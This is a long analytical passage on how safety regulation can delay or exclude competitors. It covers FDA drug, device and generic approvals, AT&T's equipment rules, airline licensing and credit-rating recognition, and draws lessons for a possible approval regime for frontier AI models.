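The best-known attempt to measure what the amendments cost came from the economist Sam Peltzman. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, began by estimating how many new drugs companies would have introduced without them. His equation was

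n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) that companies introduce in a year. X measures the size of the prescription market about two years earlier, P measures spending on doctors' services at that same time, and N is the number of such drugs already introduced. The letters a, b, c and k are constants, which Peltzman estimated from data for 1948 to 1962. The equation accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in those years. With the figures for later years, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced 16.

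Peltzman tested whether the missing 25 drugs a year would have been worthless. He reasoned that if advertising had tricked doctors into buying useless drugs before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand shortly after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference. By his estimates, as Seidman reports them, the amendments saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million through the loss of new drugs and information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

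The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. It had, but Peltzman's equation had accounted for nearly all of the earlier fall, from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. The FDA also argued that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the agency's criteria for importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant shift.

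His prediction rests on only 15 annual observations, which is few for an equation with four constants, but a comparison with Britain gives it some independent support. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Peltzman's valuation of the missing drugs is easier to attack, because he inferred a drug's worth from what doctors bought. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, objected that doctors often prescribe badly. Evidence for his view accumulated over the next decade as the FDA re-examined the drugs it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, about a third of which it eventually judged ineffective. But Mulligan (2021) points out in *Peltzman Revisited* that drugs the American Medical Association labelled ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the amendments than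 before. So there was more waste before 1962 than Peltzman thought, but it is less clear that the law eliminated it.

None of this shows that big companies captured the FDA. The law resulted from a poisoning scandal and the efforts of a senator hostile to the industry. Yet a 1990 study by Lacy Glenn Thomas found that innovation fell more sharply at small firms than at large ones. Stigler's theory would predict this heavier burden on small firms, although the law's origins don't fit the theory at all.

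Some of the delay came from officials, not companies. Seidman describes an FDA official who could block approvals of heart drugs and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. The official's superiors had little reason to hurry him. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner, complained that Congress had often held hearings on drugs the agency approved but, as far as he could find, never on its failure to approve a drug.

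### Why a neutral regulator may favour established firms

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the standard for proving capture, built a mathematical model in which no drug company has any political influence and all of them make equally good products. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) reports that larger and older firms still get faster approvals in this model.

The regulator in his model cares about its reputation for protecting the public. If it approves a dangerous drug, recalling the drug later won't restore that reputation, so it treats each approval as irreversible. Waiting gives it more information, but patients who want the drug press the regulator to decide, so it has to choose how long to wait.

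As results come in, the regulator revises its estimate of how dangerous the drug is. Its remaining uncertainty after t months of review, measured as a variance, is

S(t) = 1 / (1/v + t/σ²)

where v is its uncertainty at the start and σ² measures how noisy the results are. It approves the drug once the estimated danger falls below a threshold, and it sets that threshold more leniently as its uncertainty shrinks.

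Established firms benefit, even though nobody at the agency prefers them, because v is smaller for them. Part of the initial uncertainty concerns the drug and part concerns the company that made it. In Carpenter's model, the company's part is 1 for an unknown firm and falls to 1/(1 + M) for a firm whose M earlier drugs all won approval. If the drug's part is also 1 and σ² is 10, v is 2 for a newcomer and 1.2 for a firm with four approved drugs. The regulator then needs 15 months to reduce its uncertainty to 0.5 for the newcomer and under 12 for the established firm. In the full model, the length of the review also depends on how dangerous the drug appears.

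Carpenter shows that a familiar company with a below-average safety record can get faster approval than an unknown one, if its record is not too bad and the review is fairly short. The regulator expects a somewhat worse product from the familiar company but has less left to find out.

The other advantage goes to companies that are early to treat a disease. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a drug that helps them stop lobbying for another. AIDS activists behaved much like this. They crowded FDA headquarters when they wanted the agency to approve the drug ddI, but when they were angry about the price of AZT, which it had already approved, they protested on Wall Street. The pressure to approve a new drug therefore comes from patients whom no existing drug has helped. Leaving aside drugs still in development, the regulator's gain from approving the Nth drug for a disease is proportional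 to

L × g_N × (1 − g_1) × (1 − g_2) × … × (1 − g_(N−1))

L is the number of patients and each g is the share of patients that a drug cures. Carpenter multiplies this by the strength of the patients' political organisation.

If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures half of them, approving it satisfies 50,000. A second drug that is just as good can cure only half of those who remain, or 25,000. Even a drug that works for 70 per cent of patients would cure only 35,000 of them, so the regulator has less reason to hurry with the better drug. The pattern reverses if the first drug cures 10 per cent of patients and the second cures 90 per cent. The first then satisfies 10,000 people and the second 81,000, so the regulator will approve the second more quickly.

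The advantage comes from being early, so a start-up that reached a disease first would have it too, but Carpenter points to evidence that large firms more often get there first. Waiting is also easier for large firms.

Carpenter does not claim that the FDA is free of capture. In his model, political influence increases the early firm's advantage, so capture can operate alongside other causes. He suggests ways to tell them apart. If learning explains the advantage of large firms, most of it should disappear when researchers compare firms with the same number of previous applications. If patient pressure explains the advantage of early firms, it should be greatest where patients are well organised, whereas under capture, how well producers are organised should matter.

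The model implies that protecting an agency from lobbyists does not make it treat newcomers and established firms alike. Carpenter suggests that high staff turnover may even make the treatment less equal, because reviewers who know nothing about any applicant's history will still have heard of the famous companies.

### What the approval records show

In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004), Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues tested these explanations on 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. They attributed large firms' advantage mainly to the FDA's familiarity with them and to faster treatment of early entrants. Familiarity mattered even more after firms merged. A merger combines two companies' histories with the regulator without improving any drug, so this result fits the learning explanation well.

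*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010), a later article by several of the same researchers, focused on the order of entry. They used duration analysis, a statistical method that estimates how a drug's characteristics affect its chance of approval at each point in the review. They also showed that either capture or patient pressure can produce faster approvals for early entrants. A shorter wait for the first company in a market than for the second therefore doesn't show which of the two was the cause.

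Reviews can also reach the wrong decision. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, presents another mathematical model, in which a company tests its product and learns more about it than the regulator knows before deciding whether to submit it. When the testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms and to reject good ones from small firms, and the pattern reverses when the testing is long. AI developers test their models for weeks or months, while drug trials take years. If the result carries over to AI, reviews that follow such short testing would be too lenient with incumbents and too strict with entrants, even if the reviewers were honest.

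### Medical devices: the pioneer waits longer

The FDA also reviews medical devices, where the first company in a market is at a disadvantage. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first product in a new category of device spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in review than later ones, implying about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. An earlier conference version describes the data as approvals from 1977 to 2007 and compares each pioneer with the first company that followed it.

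Stern attributed the delay largely to missing guidelines and found that the novelty of the technology explained little of it. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that some implantable heart defibrillators went into a new category in 1998 because their makers had modified them, and that they met the usual pioneer's delay even though the FDA had years of experience with defibrillators. Reviews often became shorter when the agency published guidance on what it wanted to see from a type of device.

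Stern estimated that the delay added about $6.7 million to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market, which averaged $94 million. Fierce Biotech's *Study* adds that private companies with revenue under $500 million made 14 per cent of follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of truly new ones. The delay may have discouraged them, or they may have lacked the money for pioneering research.

The two sets of results are compatible, because in both cases companies wait while the regulator learns. A drug company that enters a new disease market faces a familiar procedure and patients who are eager for treatment. The maker of a new kind of device waits while officials decide what evidence to require, and its competitors then benefit from that decision. Reviewing the first AI model with a new dangerous capability is probably more like reviewing a new kind of device. Once the tests are routine,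 Carpenter's familiarity effect matters more.

Lighter device rules may also help small firms. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* (2023) summarises a study of device deregulation by the economist Parker Rogers. The study found gains for small firms and those with less regulatory experience, as well as evidence that deregulation can improve safety. The safety finding is surprising enough to warrant caution about extending it to products whose failures might hurt people other than the customer.

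### Bribery in the generic-drug office

The delays described so far have innocent explanations, but in some cases companies have deliberately misused the review of generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of medicines whose patents have expired.

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let companies sell a generic without repeating the original clinical trials. They only had to show that it contained the same active ingredient and that the body absorbed it in the same way. Since the products were nearly identical, getting FDA approval before a competitor was worth a great deal of money.

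The generic manufacturer Mylan suspected that some of its competitors were getting unfairly quick approvals. It hired private detectives, who searched the household rubbish of Charles Chang, an FDA branch chief, and took what they found to a congressional committee. In 1989 Chang and two other FDA employees pleaded guilty to taking illegal gifts or payments from generic companies. Par Pharmaceutical and its subsidiary Quad pleaded guilty to providing them. Investigators then found that some manufacturers had cheated in their tests. Vitarine, for instance, had submitted results from the brand-name drug as if they came from its own copy. In 1992 Congress passed a law that allowed the FDA to bar offenders from the industry.

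This is about as clear as evidence of misuse gets, because the payments established both action and intent. The wrongdoing lay in how particular files were handled, so reading the approval rules would not have revealed it. The beneficiaries were fairly new companies competing with other new companies, not the brand-name giants that theories of capture usually blame. Mylan was right about the wrongdoing, even though it had an obvious interest in damaging its competitors.

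### Petitions against competitors

Brand-name drug companies can legally slow generics by filing "citizen petitions" with the FDA. Anyone may file one to ask the agency to take or refuse some action, and a company can use one to argue that a generic copy of its drug would be unsafe or would not work the same way.

Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, consider a brand-name drug with $1 billion in annual sales. If generics would take 80 per cent of the market in their first year, at a 40 per cent discount, then keeping them out for that year transfers about $320 million from purchasers to the brand-name company. That is nearly $27 million a month, so even a petition with little chance of success can pay for itself if the FDA delays the generic while it reviews the petition.

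Michael Carrier, a law professor, and Daryl Wander found that the FDA denied 81 per cent of brand-name companies' petitions against generics between 2001 and 2010. Carrier and Carl Minniti found a denial rate of 92 per cent between 2011 and 2015 for petitions that could delay a generic. A denial does not prove bad faith, since a company may honestly worry about a copy of its drug and be mistaken. Still, petitions that are denied this often are a poor way to find unsafe medicines. The FDA cannot ignore them, however, because one could identify a real danger.

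In 2007, Congress tried to remove the reward for delay. Under section 505(q) of the drug law, the FDA may not hold up a generic because of a petition unless it decides that the delay is necessary to protect public health. The FDA also had to answer these petitions within 180 days, a limit Congress cut to 150 in 2012. Petitioners must certify when they learned of the facts they rely on and disclose who is paying them. The higher denial rate in Carrier's later study suggests that weak petitions continued, but the two studies covered somewhat different sets of petitions, so comparing them does not cleanly show what changed after the law.

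The most persistent petitioner on record may be ViroPharma, which sold Vancocin capsules for a dangerous bowel infection. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, the company made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits between 2006 and 2012 to keep generics off the market. The FDA rejected its arguments and approved generic versions in April 2012. The FTC sued in 2017, after Shire had bought ViroPharma. A court dismissed the case because the FTC had used a power that covers only violations under way or about to happen, and ViroPharma had stopped five years earlier. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019. The courts never decided whether the campaign had been illegal, so a company may reasonably conclude that the authorities must act before such a campaign ends.

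Patent suits are an even clearer example of a complaint that automatically holds up approval. If a brand-name company promptly sues a generic applicant over a patent on the FDA's list, the agency cannot give the generic final approval for up to 30 months unless the court decides sooner. Hemphill and Sampat explain that the block applies even if the patent is invalid or should not have been listed, and the FDA does not check. Companies have responded by listing more patents. The median number per new drug rose from one for drugs approved in 1985–87 to seven for those approved in 2012–14. The actual delay is often shorter than 30 months, because some of that time may pass before the generic could have entered the market anyway. The law also encourages challenges by giving the first generic company to contest a patent 180 days without competition from other generics.

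### Safety programmes as a reason to refuse samples

A generic company needs samples of the original drug to show that its copy matches, and it normally buys them from a wholesaler. For some dangerous drugs, however, the FDA requires a safety programme that may restrict who can handle or receive the product. Several brand-name companies cited these restrictions as a reason not to sell samples to generic companies.

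Thalidomide was one of the drugs in dispute. It had returned to the market as a treatment for a complication of leprosy and later for a blood cancer, under strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The controls were clearly justified, but Mylan sued the manufacturer, Celgene, in 2014, alleging that it had used them as a pretext to withhold samples. Mylan said it wanted the samples only for laboratory tests comparing its own capsule with Celgene's.

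By 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 enquiries from generic companies about trouble getting samples. Congress responded in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, which lets a generic company sue if the brand-name company does not provide enough samples on reasonable commercial terms. The court can order the sale and impose a penalty as high as the brand-name company's revenue from the drug during the refusal. If the drug has a restrictive safety programme, the generic company must first get the FDA's authorisation and show that it will handle the samples safely. The law thus keeps the safety protection but no longer lets the brand-name company decide which competitors may have samples.

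### Fees and deadlines

By the late 1980s patients and drug companies agreed that the FDA was too slow. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge companies for reviewing new drugs. In return the FDA committed to deadlines, initially 12 months for most drugs and six for those that promised a major improvement. It later shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months.

The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The fees paid for more reviewers, and the deadlines gave them a reason to finish.

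Some critics suspect that an agency funded by industry will be lenient. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter blames the system's faults on the legislation itself, not on the companies or the regulator. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that FDA approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those last weeks later had more safety problems, such as withdrawals and severe warnings, than drugs approved at other times. A difficult drug is more likely to use up all the available time, so part of this difference may come from the drugs rather than the rush. But the comparison included drugs approved after the deadline, which one would expect to be at least as difficult.

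Tomas Philipson and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2008. Mulligan reports their finding that the 1992 reforms brought large benefits to patients and companies with minimal loss of safety. Both results can be right, because Philipson's team assessed the reforms as a whole, while Carpenter's examined the timing of individual decisions. Faster reviews could be worthwhile overall even if decisions made just before a deadline tend to be worse.

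Since 2012 the FDA has offered "breakthrough" status to drugs for serious conditions whose early results look much better than those of existing treatments. Senior officials advise the company throughout development. A study reported in ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) found that the programme brought drugs to market faster while maintaining safety. Close contact between a regulator and a company can therefore be useful, though people who allege capture also tend to point to it. Congress and the FDA have created several other faster routes, including accelerated approval, which relies on indirect signs that a drug works. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that more than a tenth of new drugs since 1992 have come through that route.

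Fees did not work as well for generics, at least at first. Congress introduced them in 2012, and Mulligan reports that the median approval time then rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. The law had required a decision within 180 days since 1984. He suggests the reason is that faster approval of new drugs pleases manufacturers, patients and the FDA, while faster approval of generics takes money from companies whose patents have expired, and perhaps from a company selling the only generic version of a drug. FDA figures indicate how much such a company could lose, since generics sold for 6 per cent less than the brand when one generic was approved and 48 per cent less when two were.

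In 2017 Scott Gottlieb, a critic of the FDA's slowness, took charge of the agency and gave priority to competition. Congress also told the agency to review generics sooner when patents had expired and there were few competitors. Generic approvals rose from about 54 a month in the two years before his arrival to 73 during his tenure, then fell to 61 in the two years after he left. Teva, which owned about 1,600 of the roughly 10,000 existing generic approvals, warned investors that more approvals meant lower profits. Mulligan, who served in the Trump administration that made these changes, doesn't separate the effect of the law from that of Gottlieb's management. Still, the episode suggests that fees alone won't shorten a queue unless promoting competition is part of the reviewer's job.

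### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether approval regulation could work for frontier models. They define it as a system that requires a minimum amount of experimentation and makes permission to sell depend at least partly on the results. By that definition, existing AI reviews include some of the experimentation but don't determine whether a company may sell its model. The history of drug regulation gives some support for adding that requirement, because companies began to run rigorous clinical trials on a large scale only when they could no longer sell drugs without them.

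The comparison is weaker because an AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A pill has a fixed formula, and the FDA approves it for stated uses. A developer can retrain a model after release or connect it to new tools, and a customer can adapt it for a purpose that nobody tested. An authority would have to decide which changes require a new review. Reviewing every change would leave companies that update often waiting much of the time, while reviewing too few would leave people using models that differ from the ones the authority approved.

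Carpenter and Ezell also point out that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms from AI. A drug trial can estimate how many patients in a thousand will suffer liver damage, but no comparable trial estimates the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid. In Carpenter's earlier model, a longer review steadily reduces the regulator's uncertainty, which makes waiting worthwhile and makes it possible to say when to stop. If further testing reduces the uncertainty little, a reviewer can justify almost any delay, and an outsider will find it hard to show that the delay was excessive.

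Unlike a drug, which mostly harms the person who takes it, an AI model may also harm people who never used it. Responsibility for the model is divided among its developer, the companies that build on it and the users, so an authority that licenses only the developer may miss risks that arise later. These differences weaken the case for copying the FDA, but they also weaken the argument, often made by critics of drug regulation, that customers can look after themselves.

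The most obvious practical difference between drugs and AI models is how quickly they become outdated. In November 2026 METR estimated that the length of task AI models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 2.8 times during the ten months the FDA aims to take to review a standard drug. A drug delayed by ten months is still the same drug, and its patent usually has years to run. An AI model would probably be outdated after the same wait, so a competitor could do serious damage by securing a small fraction of that delay.

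## What do telephones, airlines, credit ratings and aircraft show?

For much of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) decided for itself which devices were safe to connect to its network. It therefore had less need to persuade anyone than drug companies did, which had to convince the FDA to act if they wanted to delay a competitor.

AT&T ran the long-distance lines and served areas with more than 80 per cent of American telephones, according to *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a Second Circuit ruling in a later antitrust case. It also supplied nearly all the telephones and office switchboards on those lines, mostly from its own factories. Its tariff, the document that set out its prices and conditions of service, forbade customers to attach equipment it hadn't provided, and AT&T could cut off those who did.

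It gave safety as the reason. A telephone sends electrical signals into the network, so a faulty one could injure a line worker or disrupt other people's calls. State regulators accepted this argument, and so did the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which began regulating telephones in 1934.

### A cup on the mouthpiece

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. Its makers had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. When the telephone companies told shops and customers that the tariff banned it, some distributors stopped selling it. The makers complained to the FCC in December 1948. The commissioners heard the final arguments in November 1951 and then took four years to reject the complaint.

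The commissioners agreed that the cup damaged no equipment. AT&T's only claim of physical harm was that the clumsy device would leave more receivers off the hook, which they dismissed as largely conjectural. But when a speaker pressed the cup to their face, the listener heard a quieter and somewhat distorted voice, and the commissioners counted this as a detriment to the public.

In *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the decision. The judges noted that a caller could muffle the sound just as well by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that only the two people on the line would notice. They said customers were entitled to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

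In a footnote to the opinion, the D.C. Circuit judges noted that AT&T could sell its own attachments until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. They thought this inherently unfair, and more so when the FCC was slow. Under such an arrangement, a four-year backlog delays the entrant by four years without delaying the incumbent.

In 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that didn't harm its staff, its equipment or its service to others. AT&T rewrote the tariff but still stopped customers from connecting their own telephone systems.

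### Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, sold the Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio when an operator placed the handset in its cradle. He sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while the telephone companies warned their customers not to use them. Carter sued under the antitrust laws, and the courts sent the technical questions to the FCC.

AT&T argued that it could be responsible for the network only if it controlled every part, and that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC found no adequate evidence for either claim. The Carterfone did no harm, and the FCC faulted the tariff for banning "harmless as well as harmful devices". AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards and keep out equipment that caused damage.

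An FCC hearing examiner had excused the earlier ban because the telephone companies hadn't known that the Carterfone was harmless. The commissioners disagreed, because the companies had banned it without regard to its effects, so their ignorance was irrelevant. On this reasoning, an incumbent that claims a rival's product is dangerous should have tested it, or at least be applying a rule that would allow the product if it were shown to be harmless.

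The FCC was partly to blame. It had let the tariff take effect in 1957, and for years its staff had cited the ban in reply to enquiries without questioning whether it was lawful.

### The protective connecting arrangement

AT&T responded with a new tariff. Customers could now buy equipment from other companies, but to wire it into the network they had to use a "protective connecting arrangement", a box that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. AT&T also insisted on providing the unit that sent control signals into the network, which in an ordinary telephone is the dial.

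The tariff already contained measurable safety limits. For example, the power of a signal reaching the local exchange, averaged over any three seconds, could not exceed about 0.06 milliwatts (12 decibels below one milliwatt). Equipment wired directly to the network had to meet these limits and also use the box.

Twenty-nine parties commented on the tariff, and many of them objected. In the FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the majority let the tariff take effect in January 1969 but said they weren't approving it. They reasoned that the Carterfone decision was about additions to the telephone system, not replacements for parts of it, and sent the remaining disputes to informal technical meetings. Nicholas Johnson, the commissioner who had written the Carterfone opinion, dissented. He compared AT&T to an electric company that demanded a monopoly on toasters. He predicted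 that the telephone companies and their large customers would be well represented at the closed meetings, while ordinary subscribers would barely know about them.

The box often cost customers more than they saved by buying from an independent supplier, according to the Cato Institute's *Deregulating Telecommunications*. The telephone companies said they charged only what the boxes cost them. Even if that was true, the boxes could still protect AT&T's sales because, in Salop and Scheffman's terms, they raised competitors' marginal cost on every sale and left AT&T's average cost about the same.

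### What the company's own files contained

Litton, an electronics manufacturer, began selling office telephone systems in 1971. By its own figures, it was making nearly a quarter of independent suppliers' sales within a year and a half. It gave up the business in early 1974 and sued AT&T.

The trial produced the kind of evidence that allegations of capture usually lack. In 1968 an AT&T task force described the requirement for a protective connecting device as "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment. According to a 1971 internal report, telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm" from connected equipment, and another internal report in 1972 recommended dropping the requirement. Litton also told the jury about two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard. The hotel that leased its switchboard from AT&T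 did not need the device, but the one that bought from the manufacturer did.

In its defence, AT&T could point to a National Academy of Sciences study, commissioned by the FCC, which found that unsuitable equipment could harm the network and that the box was an appropriate safeguard. The study also concluded that certifying equipment could work, but that a public agency should run the system. AT&T said it had feared antitrust suits if it enforced standards on competitors. Several state regulators took its side. AT&T blamed Litton's failure on weak products and executives who had bribed their way into contracts.

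The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and awarded Litton about $92 million, which the law tripled to $277 million. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict in 1983. Appeal judges reviewing a jury verdict must read the evidence in the winner's favour, so their ruling shows that the jury could reasonably believe Litton, not that every allegation was true. The FCC never approved the connecting device. The case is therefore stronger evidence that AT&T misused a safety claim than that it had captured the FCC, whose main fault was to let AT&T's rule stand while it studied the matter.

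American law usually protects companies that lobby the government, even when they hope to damage a competitor. The judges held that this protection did not shield AT&T from Litton's claim as a competitor, because AT&T had itself decided to impose the tariff. A developer that merely urged a government to test a rival's AI model would have a stronger defence.

### How published criteria replaced AT&T's judgement

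In November 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme as Part 68 of its rules. In 1976 the FCC extended the programme to office systems with built-in protective circuits. The telephone companies and state regulators fought the programme in court until October 1977, more than nine years after the Carterfone decision. In April 1978 the FCC stopped requiring special protective circuits in office systems that were properly registered and installed.

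The Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), which upheld the programme, describes how it worked. A manufacturer showed the FCC that a model met the technical specifications. Once the FCC registered the model, customers could connect any unit of it without AT&T's box. A manufacturer that found registration too burdensome could keep using the box. The telephone companies also had to register their own new equipment, although the FCC exempted almost everything they had already installed. New products from AT&T and its competitors now had to pass the same test, which removed much of the unfairness the D.C. Circuit had noticed 20 years earlier.

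The specifications covered a short list of harms. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) gives four:

- electrical hazards to telephone workers
- damage to telephone company equipment
- faults in the billing equipment
- worse service for people other than those on the call

The FCC's reviewers left customers to judge whether a telephone sounded good or broke after a month. This narrow scope gave the reviewers few excuses for delay. A manufacturer could measure its product against the published limits before applying and, if refused, could ask which limit the product had exceeded.

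AT&T's knowledge still shaped the rules. Few people outside the telephone companies understood how equipment affected the network, so the FCC based its first criteria largely on the companies' internal standards. It also accepted suggestions from them that, by their own estimate, cut the cost of registration by $250 million. The companies lost only the power to apply the standards themselves. The Fourth Circuit judges said the companies were trying to keep "private lawmaking authority over independent manufacturers".

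One judge, Emory Widener, dissented out of concern for people whose only telephone was at home. The companies said that high prices for office equipment helped keep home service cheap, and he expected competition to raise household bills. The majority found the companies' claims of lost revenue unsupported and noted that the FCC had promised relief to any company that could prove serious injury. Widener was worried about who pays for telephone service, and a network safety rule is a poor way to decide that.

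Published criteria went out of date, and the FCC had to hold a formal proceeding to change them. In the meantime, it granted waivers to let some new technology, including early broadband equipment, onto the network. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of criteria with a few pages of principles. Accredited bodies now write the detailed standards, and an industry council with balanced membership publishes them. A manufacturer can declare that its own product complies or hire a private certifier. The FCC kept the power to enforce the standards and hear appeals.

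By then, competing manufacturers and private laboratories had developed their own expertise. A similar council in 1975 would have had to rely heavily on AT&T's engineers.

### What happened to entry

The trade publication No Jitter (2008) put AT&T's share of American office switchboard sales at about 90 per cent at its height. Forty years after the Carterfone decision, the successors to AT&T's equipment business had about 22 per cent. Customers also gained a wide choice of cheap telephones, as well as modems and answering machines.

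The change took time. *A Baseline Study of the Telephone Terminal and Switching Equipment Industry* (Fletcher and Schill, 1979) counted 38 American producers in 1977, but four of them made 90 per cent of shipments. Those figures include the equipment inside telephone exchanges, which the connecting device didn't affect. Sales to buyers with no corporate tie to the manufacturer were growing fast and had reached $618 million, of which imports supplied 17 per cent.

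Registration helped newcomers by letting them sell without adding the price of AT&T's box to their own, but it wasn't the only thing that helped them. Electronic switchboards were replacing electromechanical ones at the time. In 1972 manufacturers shipped 13 electromechanical switchboards for every electronic one, and by 1977 they shipped three electronic ones for every electromechanical one. A company starting from nothing had less to lose from this shift than AT&T did. The court-ordered break-up of AT&T in January 1984 then separated its factories from the local telephone companies that had been their main customers. *Changes in the U.S. Telecommunications Industry* (Graves, Fletcher and colleagues, 1984) estimated that AT&T had until then supplied the equipment for about 85 per cent of the country's lines.

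### Airlines: a barrier without a safety claim

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines from 1938, gave a different reason for keeping newcomers out. An airline needed the board's permission to fly a route between states, and to get it had to show that the public needed the service. The board licensed 16 existing airlines as "trunk" carriers, which flew the main routes, and allowed no new ones over the next 40 years. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy reported in 1975 that the board had received 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. Mergers had meanwhile cut the number of trunk carriers to ten.

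The board did license smaller airlines after the Second World War to serve minor cities, but it generally kept them off the main routes. It could also block an application by delaying its decision. World Airways asked in 1967 to fly between New York and Los Angeles at low fares. After more than six years, the board dismissed the application because the evidence had become stale.

Congress had created the board when airlines were losing money and bidding recklessly for government mail contracts, and had told it to develop a sound industry. The board's members feared that open entry would push fares below cost. They also wanted profits from busy routes to pay for flights to small towns. The airlines had supported the 1938 law and mostly defended the system to the end. It didn't make them especially rich, though, because they competed for passengers with extra flights and better meals.

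None of this was a judgement about safety. The board wrote safety rules in its early years, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took over that task in 1958. Pacific Southwest in California and Southwest in Texas each flew only within one state, so they didn't need the board's permission to start, but they still had to follow federal safety rules. They charged roughly half as much as airlines the board regulated did on interstate routes of similar length.

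The board's last chairmen, especially the economist Alfred Kahn, began to relax its controls, and Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The board closed at the end of 1984. Many new airlines started, including People Express, but most of them failed or merged with others, as did some famous old ones. The Government Accountability Office, formerly the General Accounting Office, reported in 2006 that the median fare, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by almost 40 per cent since 1980. Fares had also been falling before deregulation, so the law can't account for the whole decline. Accident rates continued to fall, which suggests that the limit on entry hadn't been keeping passengers safe.

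### Credit ratings: who approves the evaluators?

If a law requires developers to get an outside evaluation, someone has to decide which evaluators count. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faced a similar task in 1975, when it let brokers hold less capital against bonds that "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" rated as safer. It didn't define the phrase. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch qualified from the start.

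Any other agency had to ask the SEC's staff for a letter saying that they wouldn't object if brokers relied on its ratings. The staff's main test was whether the market already recognised the agency. But investors had little use for ratings that the SEC didn't accept, so a new agency needed the SEC's acceptance to gain the market recognition that the test required. The Justice Department warned the SEC in 1998 that this test was a serious barrier to entry. In the first 25 years the staff admitted only four more agencies, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the total to three again. Egan-Jones, an agency that investors paid, applied in 1998 and got SEC recognition in December 2007.

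By then Congress had passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which let an agency register if it met published conditions, including three years in business and, in most cases, statements from ten large investors who used its ratings. The SEC had 90 days to register the applicant or begin proceedings to refuse. Ten agencies had registered by late 2008.

The market hardly changed. More than a decade later, the three oldest agencies still accounted for about 95 per cent of outstanding ratings in the SEC's annual counts. Those counts are mostly government bonds, and smaller agencies have done better in areas such as insurance. New agencies could get legal permission to issue ratings, but they lacked the reputation of the old ones, which investors knew and many funds' internal rules mentioned.

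Letting in new agencies also didn't change who paid for ratings. Investors bought them until the early 1970s, when the large agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. An issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous, so more competition among agencies may lower standards.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. One possible cause is that issuers paid the agencies for their ratings. Another is that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, and an honest agency with the same models would have made many of the same mistakes. But a Senate subcommittee published internal emails in which agency employees worried about losing business if their standards were too strict.

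Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't fully solve the problem. Investors who own a bond don't want it downgraded, and those who haven't paid can often learn the rating anyway. In 2013 the SEC penalised Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, for overstating its experience when it applied to rate more kinds of securities. An AI evaluator that the developer selects and pays would have the full issuer-pays problem, no matter how open the process for approving evaluators is.

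### The 737 MAX: checking one's own work

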